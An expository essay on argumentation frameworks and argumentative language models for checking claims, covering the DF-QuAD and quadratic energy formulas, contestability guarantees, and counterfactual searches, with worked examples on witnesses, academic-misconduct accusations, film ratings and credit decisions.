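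They prove that the same can happen with scientific studies when only successes get published. Take weak studies that succeed 20% of the time if a hypothesis is true and 5% if it is false, and strong studies that succeed 90% and 1% of the time. On its own, a weak success multiplies the odds of the hypothesis by 4. But suppose researchers run an average of five studies of each kind per hypothesis, and interest varies widely between hypotheses (here, following an exponential distribution). Each published weak success then multiplies the odds by 0.8, because it suggests that many studies were run, which makes a shortage of strong successes stronger evidence against the hypothesis.

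All these inferences require that better evidence would have turned up if it existed. That is a reasonable assumption about a bank with a legal department, but a student accused of cheating may not know that his word processor kept his drafts, or that anyone would want to see them. If he offers only a friend's word, we can infer little about what other evidence exists. A system that penalised weak submissions from everybody would make the same mistake as a reader who marked James down because his tutor did not discuss his algebra.

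Other reversals have no such justification. People sometimes become less confident when weak support follows strong support, which *The Dilution Effect and Information Integration in Perceptual Decision Making* attributes to averaging the two instead of adding them. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, testimony for a claim raised belief when it came from a reliable source and lowered it when it came from an unreliable one. The drop makes sense only if the unreliable source is more likely to assert the claim when the claim is false than when it is true. Testimony from someone who is guessing should not change belief.

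### All else equal

A defender of monotonicity can reply that it applies only when all else is equal. In the simple line-up model, if the line-up was fair, the probability of guilt after one, two and three identifications is 0.91, 0.99 and 0.999. If it was rigged, the probability stays at 0.5. Another identification doesn't lower the probability of guilt in either case. The overall probability falls only because each identification also makes it more likely that the line-up was rigged, so all else is not equal.

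An argument graph can represent this with a separate attacker, "the line-up was rigged". The claim of guilt gets a base score of 0.5, and the attacker's score is the probability of rigging in the table. The identifications together get the score that would raise the claim to its fair-line-up probability if nothing attacked it. After three witnesses, support is 0.998 and attack is 0.139, so DF-QuAD gives 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.998 − 0.139) = 0.93. After ten, support is almost 1 and attack is 0.954, which gives 0.52. These results match the Bayesian answers, and the formula is still monotonic because the drop comes from the stronger attack.

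This makes a practical difference because it gives people something to contest. The prosecution can answer the rigging argument with a recording showing that the line-up was fair, and a tenth witness then strengthens its case. If the system simply distrusted unanimity, the prosecution would have no argument to answer.

But the monotonicity guarantee now covers less than it seemed to. The rigging argument's score has to rise with each identification, and DF-QuAD does not raise it automatically. If the designer leaves the score at 0.01, ten unanimous witnesses raise the claim to 0.995, which is monotonic but badly wrong. If the designer links the score to the witnesses, each witness supports the claim directly and also attacks it through the rigging argument, so adding a witness can still move the verdict against the person who adds one.

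The defence can also excuse too much. Someone could defend the language model that granted bail after an added felony by arguing that the felony was also evidence of an overzealous prosecutor, which counted in the defendant's favour. With enough ingenuity, people could attribute nearly any reversal to a hidden argument for the other side. It seems fair to accept the defence only if the system states the opposing argument openly, where people can dispute it, and applies it to similar cases. The defence is also easier to accept for reports than for established facts. A tenth witness statement is also evidence of how the police collected the statements, but once a court has accepted that a defendant has a third felony, that felony should not help him get bail.

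Prakken discusses the same problem in legal logic in *A Study of Accrual of Arguments, with Applications to Evidential Reasoning*, and takes it as a principle that reasons can be weaker together than apart. Heat and rain may each be a reason not to go jogging, but a particular runner may enjoy the two combined. Similarly, two witnesses who agree may be less convincing than either alone if they belong to a group whose members back each other up more often when they are lying. Prakken concludes that the strength of a combination can't in general be calculated from the strengths of its parts, which is how DF-QuAD's formula calculates combined support.

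One remedy is to read each reason as holding "all other things being equal" and to write a separate rule for the combination, which replaces the individual rules whenever it applies. This handles the jogger, but it needs a rule for every combination, and ten witnesses have 1,013 combinations of two or more. Contesting also becomes awkward. If Andy and Bob both testify and someone shows that Bob is unreliable, the objection blocks only the rule for Bob's testimony, so they have to repeat it against every combination that includes him. Prakken prefers to let people dispute each witness first and combine only those who survive, as in an ordinary argument.

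Even then, two arguments can be weaker together than either is alone. A later paper, Prakken's *Argument Accrual, ASPIC+ and Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks*, includes a case in which either of two arguments would defeat an opposing one by itself, but the two together lose to it. Refuting one of them would therefore help the side that offered it. Someone who understood this would present one argument and withhold the other, which is a strange thing to reward if the system is meant to encourage people to present all their evidence.

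## Checking claims with argument graphs that a user can correct

Prakken's examples involve arguments that interfere with one another. If a system keeps its arguments separate, so that each bears on the claim in only one way, it can guarantee that supporting evidence will never weaken the claim. Freedman and colleagues built such a system and called it an argumentative language model. In it, a language model only writes and scores arguments for and against a claim. DF-QuAD, the fixed formula introduced earlier, then uses the scores to decide whether the claim is true.

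### From a claim to a verdict

The system first prompts the model for one short argument supporting the claim and one attacking it. The model may answer "N/A" if it finds no convincing argument. In a deeper version, the model also writes a supporting and an attacking argument for each of those two, which makes seven arguments including the claim. The system also prompts the model to rate, from 0% to 100%, its confidence that each argument makes a compelling case for or against the statement it addresses. This rating becomes the argument's base score. The claim's base score is either set to a neutral 0.5 or also obtained from the model.

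One of the test claims was that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral, gave the supporting argument a score of 0.85 and the attacking argument 0.70. The claim's final score was 0.75, which counts as true. With a neutral starting score of 0.5, the result would have been only 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.575. The starting score must therefore have been about 0.71, which means Mixtral rated the claim as more likely true than false before the arguments were counted. But Mixtral answered "false" when asked directly, and again when told to reason step by step.

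If the model finds no argument for or against a neutral claim, its score stays at 0.5, which Freedman and colleagues count as false. *MArgE* (2025), which combines arguments from several language models, would classify the same claim as true because its cut-off is 0.5 or more.

### How accurate the verdicts are

Freedman and colleagues tested seven language models on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. They adapted the claims from questions about common misconceptions, questions that take several steps of reasoning, and questions from medical board exams. They compared the argument graphs with direct questions and with chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. They tested GPT-4o, a larger model, only on the medical claims. The table gives the share of correct verdicts for two OpenAI models, where each argument graph has one supporter and one attacker.

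| Model and claims | Direct question | Chain of thought | Graph, model scores the claim | Graph, claim starts at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, misconceptions | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o mini, reasoning | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o mini, medical | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o, medical | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.74 |

In these rows, using the better kind of graph lowers accuracy by at most three percentage points, which seems acceptable for a verdict that people can inspect and correct. Some weaker models lost more accuracy. GPT-3.5 Turbo got 67% of the medical claims right when asked directly and 57% with either depth of graph. All these models date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are weak evidence of how current ones would do.

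The last column is more worrying because GPT-4o's accuracy falls to 0.74 when the claim starts at 0.5 and the arguments alone decide the verdict. Most of the accuracy in the better version seems to come from the model's own rating of the claim. Freedman and colleagues also tested that rating by itself, with almost the same prompt, and GPT-4o's accuracy was 0.82. Adding the arguments raised it to 0.83, a gain of about five claims in 500.

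This makes verdicts harder to contest, because the claim's own score is the only number in the graph for which the model gives no argument. If the model starts a false claim at 0.9, attack has to exceed support by at least 0.44 before the verdict changes. A user can lower the 0.9 but has no stated reasons to dispute.

The scores of the other arguments matter just as much. In *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models*, Zhou, Dejl and colleagues (2025) compared the simple confidence prompt with three more elaborate methods, which generate several texts and measure how far they agree. On the misconceptions, with a neutral start and two arguments, GPT-4o mini reached 0.75 with the simple prompt and 0.51, about chance level, with one of the alternatives. The simple prompt was the best method, or not significantly worse than the best, in all 36 combinations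 tested, though Zhou and colleagues ran each experiment only once and used fairly small models.

Prompt wording also affects accuracy. In a pilot test by Freedman and colleagues, Mixtral's accuracy on 200 claims ranged from 0.56 to 0.77 across prompts. Even when the arguments look plausible, a user can't tell from the graph alone whether its scores are any good.

### Correcting a verdict

In one of Freedman and colleagues' examples, Mixtral wrongly judged a claim false, largely because it had given the attacking argument a base score of 0.9. The user noticed a fallacy in the argument and cut its score to 0.5, which changed the verdict to true. When a neutral claim has one supporting and one attacking argument, this cut changes the verdict whenever the supporting argument's strength is above 0.5 and no higher than 0.9.

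Freedman and colleagues prove that DF-QuAD has two properties that limit how such corrections can change a claim's final strength. Base score contestability means that raising the base score of a pro argument never lowers the claim's strength, and raising the base score of a con argument never increases the claim's strength. Argument relation contestability means that adding a new pro argument to the graph never lowers the claim's strength, and adding a new con argument never increases it.

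The proof traces the effect of raising an argument's base score along the path from that argument to the claim. The increase can't lower the argument's own strength. If the argument supports the next one on the path, the next one gains strength or stays the same, and if it attacks the next one, the next one loses strength or stays the same. Weakening an argument also weakens its attack on the one after it, so a second attack on the path reverses the direction again. The claim's strength therefore can't fall if the path has an even number of attacks, and can't rise if it has an odd number.

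Adding an argument needs hardly any extra proof, because an argument with strength 0 has no effect in DF-QuAD. Adding one with a base score of 0.6 therefore has the same effect as raising an existing argument's base score from 0 to 0.6.

The invented scores for Newby's case illustrate the reversals. An objection of strength one third lowered the Turnitin argument from 0.9 to 0.6, which turned the verdict on his claim to true. Suppose the university answers the objection with a study of the detector's accuracy, scored at 0.5. Three attacks separate the study from the claim, so the study is a con argument. It halves the objection's strength to one sixth, which raises the Turnitin argument to 0.75. The claim's score drops to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.475, and the verdict returns to false.

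This improves on arguing with a chatbot, which may give way to a bad objection or ignore a good one. But the guarantee covers only the direction of the change, not whether the result is true. Someone who simply disliked Mixtral's attacking argument could also have cut its score to 0.5, and the verdict would have changed in the same way. Freedman and colleagues illustrate a changed score and an added argument, but they do not measure how often users' corrections make verdicts more accurate, and they leave evaluation with people to future work.

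*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) presents a public website where people can try this. A user enters a claim, such as that Ukraine will join the EU before 2030, and gets a graph with a slider for each argument's base score and buttons for adding supporters and attackers. The user can also type an objection into a chat, and the program can turn it into an argument and attach it where it seems relevant. This is easier than editing a graph, but a language model has to interpret the objection before the formula is applied. If the model misreads the objection and adds it as support, the formula will move the verdict the wrong way.

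### Corrections that apply to later cases

A correction on that website affects only the claim being checked. If the model makes the same mistake about the next claim, the user has to correct it again. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) describes ArgEval, a system in which corrections also apply to later cases. It was tested on treatment choices for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour.

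ArgEval uses a language model to read clinical guidelines in advance and build one argument graph for each treatment. Each argument has a condition that a program can check, such as the patient being too frail for surgery. For a new patient, the model extracts the relevant facts from the case description. The program then removes the arguments whose conditions the patient doesn't meet, and DF-QuAD scores each treatment on those that remain. Because all patients share the same graphs, changing an argument changes the treatment scores for every patient it applies to.

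The test used 360 invented patients, who differed in age, general fitness, tumour location, a tumour marker and sex. With nine possible treatments for each patient, there were 3,240 recommendations to check against rules that an oncologist had reviewed and helped to develop. The best version of ArgEval agreed with the rules in 88.2% of cases, and the better of two language models agreed in 87.8% when asked directly. But ArgEval was much more sensitive to its settings, and its worst version agreed in only 44.3%. Dejl and colleagues think this is probably because a fault in a shared graph affects every later case.

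They then took a version that matched 80.1% and corrected its advice for one patient. The version had rightly recommended a short course of radiotherapy, but it ranked two unsuitable options, a longer course and surgery, above the drug temozolomide, which was a reasonable option. They raised the scores of the arguments against the longer course and lowered the scores of those for it until the longer course's own score fell just below 0.5.

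Surgery needed a different correction. The graph already contained the right reasons not to operate, but the model had not applied them to a tumour in the thalamus, deep inside the brain. The researchers rewrote the descriptions of two of the facts the model had to extract. After both corrections, ArgEval matched 87.8% of the recommendations across all patients, about 250 more recommendations than before.

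That is a large gain from one patient's case, but the test made it easier to achieve. A third of the invented patients had tumours in the thalamus, so a mistake about operating there could recur up to 120 times. The researchers also knew the right answers when they chose what to change, whereas a doctor using the system would not. The contestability properties cover only the radiotherapy correction. They don't cover rewording a description, because that changes which arguments the program keeps, and no formula guarantees how new wording will affect a language model's output.

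Dejl and colleagues call a system globally contestable if contesting one case can produce a version that does better on others. Bad corrections also persist, so contesting can make the system worse on other cases too. Someone who moves a slider carelessly on the website spoils one verdict on their own screen, but a doctor who made a careless correction in ArgEval could change the advice given to many later patients without their knowledge. The case for checking who may make corrections, or at least reviewing the corrections, is therefore much stronger when the graph is shared.

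### Challenges that change nothing

Freedman and colleagues write in their introduction that modifying the graph will have “a measurable effect on the output”. Their two properties don't guarantee such an effect because, like monotonicity in general, they hold even for a system whose output never changes when a user challenges it.

The strict versions of the properties require the claim's strength to rise or fall whenever someone makes a relevant change. The quadratic energy rule, which Nico Potyka published in 2018, comes close to satisfying them. It adds up the strengths of the supporters and subtracts those of the attackers. For an argument with base score b:

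- Energy: E = (sum of supporters' strengths) − (sum of attackers' strengths).
- If E ≥ 0, final strength = b + (1 − b) × E²/(1 + E²).
- If E < 0, final strength = b − b × E²/(1 + E²).

In the earlier example, a neutral claim has two attackers of strength 1 and no supporters. Under quadratic energy, the claim's energy is −2, so its strength is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.10. Refuting one attacker brings the energy to −1 and the strength to 0.25. DF-QuAD gives 0 both times. The verdict is false under either rule, but with quadratic energy the challenger can see that the refutation raised the claim's strength. *Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026), which considers both rules for finding agreement between people in conflict, also reports that only quadratic energy is strictly monotonic.

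Freedman and colleagues exempt claims that have already reached a strength of 1, but the rule can also fail when a claim has a base score of 0. The claim's strength then stays at 0 until support exceeds attack, however much the user narrows the gap. *Contestability in Edge-Weighted Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks*, by Yin, Potyka and colleagues, covers such cases by exempting base scores of 0 and 1. A designer could avoid the problem by not letting anyone enter those two values.

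The stricter rule seems to sacrifice little accuracy. Freedman and colleagues ran their experiments with both rules, and the results never differed by more than five percentage points. The results were identical for a neutral claim with one supporter and one attacker, because under both rules such a claim is true if the supporter is stronger than the attacker.

The rules differ more when people flood the graph with weak arguments. Suppose a neutral claim has an attacker of strength 1, and a user adds supporters of strength 0.1 each. Under DF-QuAD, their combined support approaches 1 but never reaches it, so the claim never counts as true. Under quadratic energy, eleven supporters add up to 1.1, and the claim counts as true. A rule that guarantees every honest argument some effect also gives some effect to every copy of a bad one. That may be a reason to prefer DF-QuAD when strangers can add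 arguments, even though a good refutation sometimes has no effect under it.

A claim's strength can also move in the right direction every time without changing the verdict. ArgLLM-App offers a third formula, called Euler-based. According to *Extending Modular Semantics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation (Technical Report)* (2018), an argument's strength under this formula can't fall below the square of its base score. If the model gives a claim a base score of 0.8, counter-evidence can't bring its strength below 0.64, so with a cut-off of 0.5 the claim will always be judged true.

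The technical report calls a rule open-minded if enough evidence can move an argument's strength towards 0 or 1, whatever its starting strength. DF-QuAD and quadratic energy are both open-minded. This property probably matters more to someone contesting a verdict than strict monotonicity does, since few people would be satisfied if their score improved slightly but they were still refused.

### An argument that reaches the claim by two routes

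Vasileiou and colleagues describe argumentative language models as prototypes that work in constrained settings. One important constraint is that the graph must be a tree, with a single path from each argument to the claim, and evidence often doesn't fit this shape.

Suppose a student accused of using AI has a tutor who says that she watched him write the whole essay in one afternoon. He also has a file history that shows him editing it over a week. The file history supports his claim to have written the essay, but it contradicts the tutor, who supports the same claim. It therefore needs two links, one supporting the claim and one attacking the tutor's statement. With invented base scores of 0.5 for the claim and 0.9 for the tutor's statement, DF-QuAD gives these results:

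| Base score of the file history | Strength of the tutor's statement | Combined support | Strength of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.725 | 0.8625 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Raising the file history's score from 0 to 0.5 weakens the claim it supports. The claim is weakest when the history scores about 0.44, and the student is better off leaving the history out unless it scores above 0.89. The verdict stays true in the table only because nothing attacks the claim. If a detector's report attacks it with a strength of 0.8, the three strengths become 0.55, 0.4625 and 0.60, so the verdict goes from true to false and back to true as the student's evidence improves.

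The proof fails here because the file history is both pro and con. Its direct path to the claim crosses no attacks, and its path through the tutor's statement crosses one. Yin and colleagues state their monotonicity condition only for arguments with a single path to the target. Changing the formula doesn't solve the problem. Quadratic energy avoids it in this graph, but if the history contradicts three witnesses with base scores of 0.9, raising the history's score from 0 to 1 lowers the claim's score from 0.94 to 0.92.

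The drop isn't necessarily a mistake. A sensible judge might also become less confident, because a file history of doubtful authenticity casts doubt on the tutor without fully replacing her evidence. The identifications in the line-up also reached the claim by two routes. But a student who had relied on the guarantee would be surprised that it doesn't apply to his file history.

To fit the history into a tree, the student has to enter it twice, once as support for the claim and once as an attack on the tutor's statement. Changing either copy alone then has the guaranteed effect. But both copies represent one document, and if he gives them the same score, the results are the same as in the table. He has an incentive to score them differently, because if he sets the supporting copy to 0.5 and leaves the attacking copy at 0, the claim rises to 0.975 instead of falling to 0.8625. The formula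 can't detect this inconsistency because it treats the copies as separate arguments.

Letting people dispute the links as well as the scores seems a better solution. Yin and colleagues show that, under DF-QuAD and several other rules, giving more weight to a support link into the claim never lowers the claim's strength, even if the supporting argument also has other paths to it. This requires a graph without loops. (If arguments attack one another in a circle, the calculation may never settle on an answer.)

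The student could then argue that a week of edits is strong evidence of authorship, and raise the weight of the link from the history to the claim without strengthening the history's attack on the tutor's evidence. He could also argue that the two accounts hardly conflict, because the tutor may have watched him write the first full draft, and reduce the weight of the attack. But if he wants to argue that the file history is genuine, he has to raise its base score, which also weakens his tutor's evidence.

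## How small a change alters a film rating or a credit decision

Someone who disputes the weight of a link has to decide how far to move it. Yin and colleagues wrote a program that calculates this, and their main example is a film recommender. It uses an argument graph to rate a film by its acting, themes and writing. Acting and themes support the film, and writing attacks it. Arguments about particular actors and topics, such as Meryl Streep and romance, affect acting and themes. The base scores would come from reviews, and the link weights represent how much a particular user cares about each factor. The film is rated about 0.83, and the user wants 0.3.

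Yin and colleagues define the contestability problem as finding link weights that give a chosen argument exactly the strength someone wants, while the arguments, links and base scores stay the same. They keep the base scores fixed because those represent other people's reviews of the film. Changing weights also allows finer corrections. In their example, Ben Affleck counts in favour of either the acting or the writing of *The Town* and against the other. Changing his base score would alter both effects, but a user can revise the verdict on his acting alone by changing the weight of one link.

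### Which ratings a user can reach

Some ratings are impossible whatever the weights. An argument reaches its highest possible strength when every support link in the graph has a weight of 1 and every attack link has a weight of 0. It reaches its lowest when its direct supports are set to 0, its direct attacks are set to 1, and all other supports are set to 1 and all other attacks to 0, which makes its attackers as strong as possible.

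With the invented scores for Newby's case, his claim has a strength of 0.85 if only the support counts. If only the Turnitin attack counts, the strength falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.05. In a graph without loops, an argument's strength depends continuously on the weights, so gradually changing them from the setting that gives 0.05 to the one that gives 0.85 takes the strength through every value in between.

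A person who controls both weights can therefore get a verdict of true or false on this claim without changing any evidence, so being able to reach a verdict is no reason to accept it.

To find out which links matter most, Yin and colleagues give each one a gradient score, which measures how fast the final strength changes as the link's weight changes:

score of a link = limit, as ε approaches 0, of (strength with the weight raised by ε − current strength) / ε

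In Newby's case, the Turnitin link has a score of −0.45 and the support link 0.35. Lowering the Turnitin link's weight by 0.1 therefore raises the claim by 0.045, from 0.40 to 0.445. The sign of a link's score is predictable when the link has only one route to the claim, but may not be when it has both helpful and harmful routes, as the student's file history does.

Judging by the film's scores, the user can't have the rating she wants. The links from acting, themes and writing to the film score 0.024, 0.017 and −0.003. Even if she changed each of these weights by a full 1 in the right direction, the rating would fall by a little under 0.05, to about 0.78. Changing the links further back can't help, because once the acting and themes links have a weight of 0, nothing behind them affects the rating. Yin and colleagues don't mention this, but by this calculation from the published numbers,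 their own example of the contestability problem has no solution.

The user can adjust how much she cares about acting, but nearly all of the film's rating comes from a base score that she isn't allowed to change. That score must be close to 0.8 for the published figures to fit together. GPT-4o's verdicts on medical claims had the same weakness, since most of their accuracy came from the model's initial rating of the claim. A designer could at least show users the range of possible verdicts before inviting them to adjust anything.

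### How the program searches

The program estimates the gradient scores by raising each weight in turn by 0.00001 and recalculating the verdict. It then changes all the weights at once, each in proportion to its score, and keeps them between 0 and 1. It repeats these steps until the strength is within 0.01 of the target. If it has not reached that range after 1,000 rounds, it starts again from different weights.

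Yin and colleagues tested the program on random graphs. One set imitated recommender systems, with 100 graphs of each size. Each graph had 10 to 100 arguments and about as many links. The program always reached the target. It rarely needed more than one attempt and never needed more than four. The average run took less than 1.5 seconds under each of three formulas, and the median less than 0.12 seconds.

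Another set imitated small neural networks, the largest of which had 65 arguments and up to 904 links. The program again succeeded every time, with average run times of up to 12.5 seconds.

The perfect success rate is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers always set the target halfway between the lowest and highest possible strengths, so they knew a solution existed, and they didn't test targets near the ends of the range. Some of the recommender graphs may also have been trivial. Given how the researchers drew the links, about 13% of those graphs would have had no links leading to the rated argument. That argument's strength could never change, so the target would equal the starting value and the program would succeed without doing anything. The experiments do show that the calculation is fast enough for a website, but they involved no users, so they can't show whether anyone would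 recognise the new weights as their own preferences.

### A sufficient change need not be the smallest

The program finds weights that produce the desired strength, but it doesn't look for the smallest change. Suppose the support link in Newby's case starts with a weight of 0.5 instead of 1. The claim's strength is then 0.225. To reach a target of 0.5, the program lowers the Turnitin link's weight by about 0.38 and raises the support link's weight by about 0.30, a total change of 0.68. Lowering the Turnitin link's weight alone would require a change of only 0.61.

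Which change is smallest also depends on how size is measured. If size means straight-line distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), the program's two changes have a combined size of 0.48, smaller than the single change of 0.61. The program's answer may not be smaller in larger graphs, where the gradient scores shift as the weights change. After a failed attempt, the program may also start from weights very different from the user's and end up far from them.

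The target itself can require more change than necessary. With the support link back at 1, the Turnitin weight of two thirds used earlier brings the strength of Newby's claim to 0.55. But he only needs a strength above 0.5, which a weight just under 0.78 would give him.

For film ratings, a larger change than necessary hardly matters as long as the user likes the result. She is the authority on her own taste, so she can reasonably name a rating and let the program find weights to match. But on a question of fact, Newby would be reasoning backwards if he first chose the verdict and then asked how little weight the Turnitin score must have to produce it. He would learn from that weight what he has to prove, but he would gain no reason to believe it.

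Yin and colleagues seem to have narrowed their claim accordingly. An earlier version, *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025), said that a system's output might need challenging because of errors in the model or a mismatch with human preferences. The later version mentions only subjective preferences.

It also warns that someone could use the method to secretly steer outcomes. A film company could choose the rating it wanted, calculate the weights that would produce it, and present them as the user's own tastes. Each weight might look reasonable, and the user would have little reason to suspect that the company chose the rating first. Yin and colleagues suggest looking for ways to track and expose such changes.

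Earlier work on explaining changed rankings could help an auditor who suspects manipulation work out which edit to ask about. *Change in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation* (Kampik, Čyras and Ruiz Alarcón, 2025) gives an example in which a graph ranks selling a commodity above buying it until somebody makes three edits, which reverse the order. One edit doubles the initial strength of an argument about market conditions, and the other two add new arguments, one of which attacks the case for selling. Adding that argument alone would have reversed the ranking, and removing it alone restores the original order. Undoing the doubling alone does not, because it leaves buying and selling tied.

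One method looks for minimal sets of edits, which no longer explain the change if any edit is removed. But a minimal set may contain a very large edit, so finding the smallest change requires measuring how much each score has moved.

### Getting a credit application accepted

Kampik, Yin and colleagues (2026) provide such a measure in *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation*. In their example, a bank compares an argument for accepting a credit application with an argument for rejecting it, and accepts only if the argument for accepting ends up stronger. Initially, the argument for rejecting is stronger. The program has to find new base scores that reverse the order, but it may change the scores of only two arguments, which represent features of the application.

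A strength change explanation consists of a desired ranking of some arguments, a list of the arguments whose base scores may change, and new base scores for some or all of the listed arguments that produce the ranking. The arguments whose scores may change don't have to be the ones being ranked. In the credit example, the applicant wants to reorder "accept" and "reject" but can change only the base scores of the two features.

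The size of a change is the sum of the amounts by which the base scores move:

size = |new score − old score|, added up over all the arguments changed

The credit example uses a toy formula that adds supporters and subtracts attackers, with scores that can exceed 1. Raising one of the features by slightly more than 1 gets the application accepted. There is no smallest successful change, because for any amount above 1, a slightly smaller one also works. Kampik and colleagues therefore call a change approximately optimal, to within ε, if no other successful change is smaller by more than ε. With ε set to 1, a total change of 2 qualifies but a total of 3 doesn't, because a change of just over 1 also works and is smaller than 3 by more than 1.

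Sometimes no permitted change produces the desired ranking. This happens if two arguments are in the wrong order and none of the changeable arguments has a path to either of them. A bank could exploit this by inviting applicants to correct only details that have no bearing on the decision. Applicants could then complain, but no complaint could succeed. Such paths are easy to check for in the graph before anyone uses the system.

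Reversal is also impossible if "accept" and "reject" have the same supporters and attackers and their own base scores are fixed. Under the usual formulas, new evidence might narrow or close the gap between them, but the one with the higher base score can never end up below the other.

Kampik and colleagues also prove that a solution exists in two situations where the arguments to be ranked may be changed directly. In the first, these arguments have no supporters or attackers. In the second, none of them affects another, and permitted changes elsewhere can reduce all their supporters and attackers to 0. Both proofs work by setting the arguments' base scores to match the desired ranking. An applicant who used this method would be getting credit by declaring that the case for acceptance was strong.

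### How often the search succeeds

Kampik and colleagues tested a search program on layered graphs, in which each argument affects every argument in the next layer and the last layer contains the arguments to be ranked. For up to 100 rounds, the program measures how badly the current ranking violates the desired one, then changes the adjustable base scores to reduce the violations. The table gives the percentage of 100 random graphs for which it found the exact desired ranking under DF-QuAD, depending on which base scores were adjustable.

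| Arguments in the graph | Arguments to rank | First layer only | Middle layers only | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 3 | 0 | 83 | 100 |
| 64 | 8 | 0 | 33 | 100 |
| 99 | 3 | 3 | 87 | 100 |
| 104 | 8 | 0 | 24 | 99 |

When the program could change everything, it succeeded in all but one case, and it solved that one when given 1,000 rounds. It also succeeded every time on a separate set of graphs built so that a solution had to exist. When it failed elsewhere, there may have been no solution, or it may have stopped too early or got stuck. Putting eight arguments in an exact order is much harder than the credit decision, which involves only two.

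The first-layer column seems the most relevant to an applicant, because basic facts would normally enter such a graph there. Changing those facts almost never produced the desired ranking, likely because of how DF-QuAD combines arguments. In these graphs, an argument may have about 16 attackers and 16 supporters. If each has a strength of 0.5, the attackers have a combined strength of 1 − 0.5¹⁶, or about 0.99998, and so do the supporters. The two sides cancel out, and changing one attacker makes almost no difference. A correction to a basic fact therefore has little effect after passing through several such layers.

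The quadratic energy rule, which adds strengths together instead, did better. When only the first layer could change, the program found the ranking in 35% and 30% of the graphs with three arguments to rank, and in almost none of those with eight. Real argument graphs are usually much sparser, so these percentages are not a forecast for real applicants. But they show that a graph can be nearly impossible to contest on the facts even if it satisfies monotonicity and has a path from every fact to the verdict.

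An applicant could also use help deciding which argument to dispute. *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2026) scores each argument by how much it contributes to the gap between two others. In the paper's example, a graph classifies an animal as a zebra because it has stripes and eats plants. The stripes explain why it isn't a horse, since horses also eat plants, and its diet explains why it isn't a tiger.

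One way to score an argument is to remove it and see how much the gap between the two verdicts shrinks. Zebra has a strength of 0.875 and horse has 0.5. Without the stripes, both would have 0.75, so the stripes account for the entire gap of 0.375. Yin and colleagues consider two other scores, one based on gradients and one that averages an argument's contribution over many smaller graphs. With either of these, removing an argument scored as favouring the zebra can fail to narrow the gap. The removal score would therefore be more useful to someone who has to choose one argument to refute. A refused applicant could use it to ask why the bank preferred rejection to acceptance, and would not waste effort on a fact that helped or harmed both equally.

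### The cheapest way to change a verdict

The credit decision compares two arguments, but many verdicts depend on whether a single claim passes a threshold. Yin, Potyka and Toni (2024) had already studied this problem in *CE-QArg*, using counterfactual explanations, an idea from research on opaque models. These explanations describe how the inputs, here base scores, would have to differ for the output to change.

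In one example, a bank grants a loan if the claim for approval, which starts at 0.5, ends at 0.5 or higher. A high salary supports the claim with a base score of 0.3, but a high risk of layoffs, scored at 0.7, attacks the salary argument and reduces it to 0.09. A poor credit score attacks the claim with a base score of 0.6, which a record of late payments, scored at 0.4, raises to 0.76. The attack exceeds the support by 0.67, so the claim falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.67 = 0.165, and the bank refuses the loan.

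From an explanation that measures each argument's importance, the applicant would learn that her credit score counted most against her, but not how much it has to improve. CE-QArg searches for new base scores that would get the loan approved. The task has three versions, depending on whether the claim's strength must equal a threshold exactly, pass it by no more than a set tolerance, or pass it by any amount. The third is enough for a loan, but CE-QArg solves the second, since any solution to the second also solves the third.

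In a graph without loops, the exact version always has a solution under DF-QuAD and the other formulas Yin and colleagues consider. One solution is to set the claim's base score to the desired strength and every other base score to 0. They call this the trivial counterfactual, and it ignores the evidence and assigns the desired answer directly. If this solution is excluded, there may be no other, for instance when no other argument is connected to the claim.

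To find something better, they treat distance as cost and prefer changes that leave the base scores close to their original values:

cost = (sum over all arguments of |new score − old score|ᵖ)^(1/p)

If p is 1, this is the total change that Kampik and colleagues use, and if p is 2, it is straight-line distance. The trivial counterfactual for the loan has a total change of 2.0, because it removes all four other arguments, whose base scores add up to 2.0.

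The program raises the base scores of pro arguments and lowers those of con arguments in small steps. If an argument supports the claim by one route and attacks it by another, the program first tries a small change to see which direction helps. It changes scores faster for arguments closer to the claim, which are assumed to have more effect. The claim itself has the highest priority, direct supporters and attackers have a priority of 1, and arguments two links away have a priority of one half.

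This last choice makes sense if the only aim is to find a small change, as an example shows. Suppose a claim has a base score of 0.4, a supporter of strength 0.6 and an attacker of strength 0.7. Attack exceeds support by 0.1, so the claim's strength is 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.36. The person contesting wants to raise it to 0.5, and can do so by changing any one of the three scores.

| Score changed | Old value | New value | Cost |
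|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter | 0.6 | 0.867 | 0.27 |
| Attacker | 0.7 | 0.433 | 0.27 |
| Claim's own base score | 0.4 | 0.556 | 0.16 |

If the supporter or attacker changes, support has to exceed attack by one sixth, since 0.4 + 0.6 × ⅙ = 0.5. Attack currently exceeds support by 0.1, so the total movement needed is 0.1 + 0.167, or about 0.27. If the claim's base score changes instead, it has to rise from 0.4 to 0.5/0.9, or about 0.556, because the attack still removes a tenth of it. That rise of about 0.16 is the smaller change, so the easiest way to contest the verdict is to assert the conclusion more confidently.

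The reason is that evidence affects the claim only partially. Each 0.1 added to the supporter raises the claim by 0.04 while attack exceeds support, and by 0.06 once support exceeds attack. Adding 0.1 to the claim's base score raises the claim by 0.09. The base score has the larger effect unless the evidence is very one-sided.

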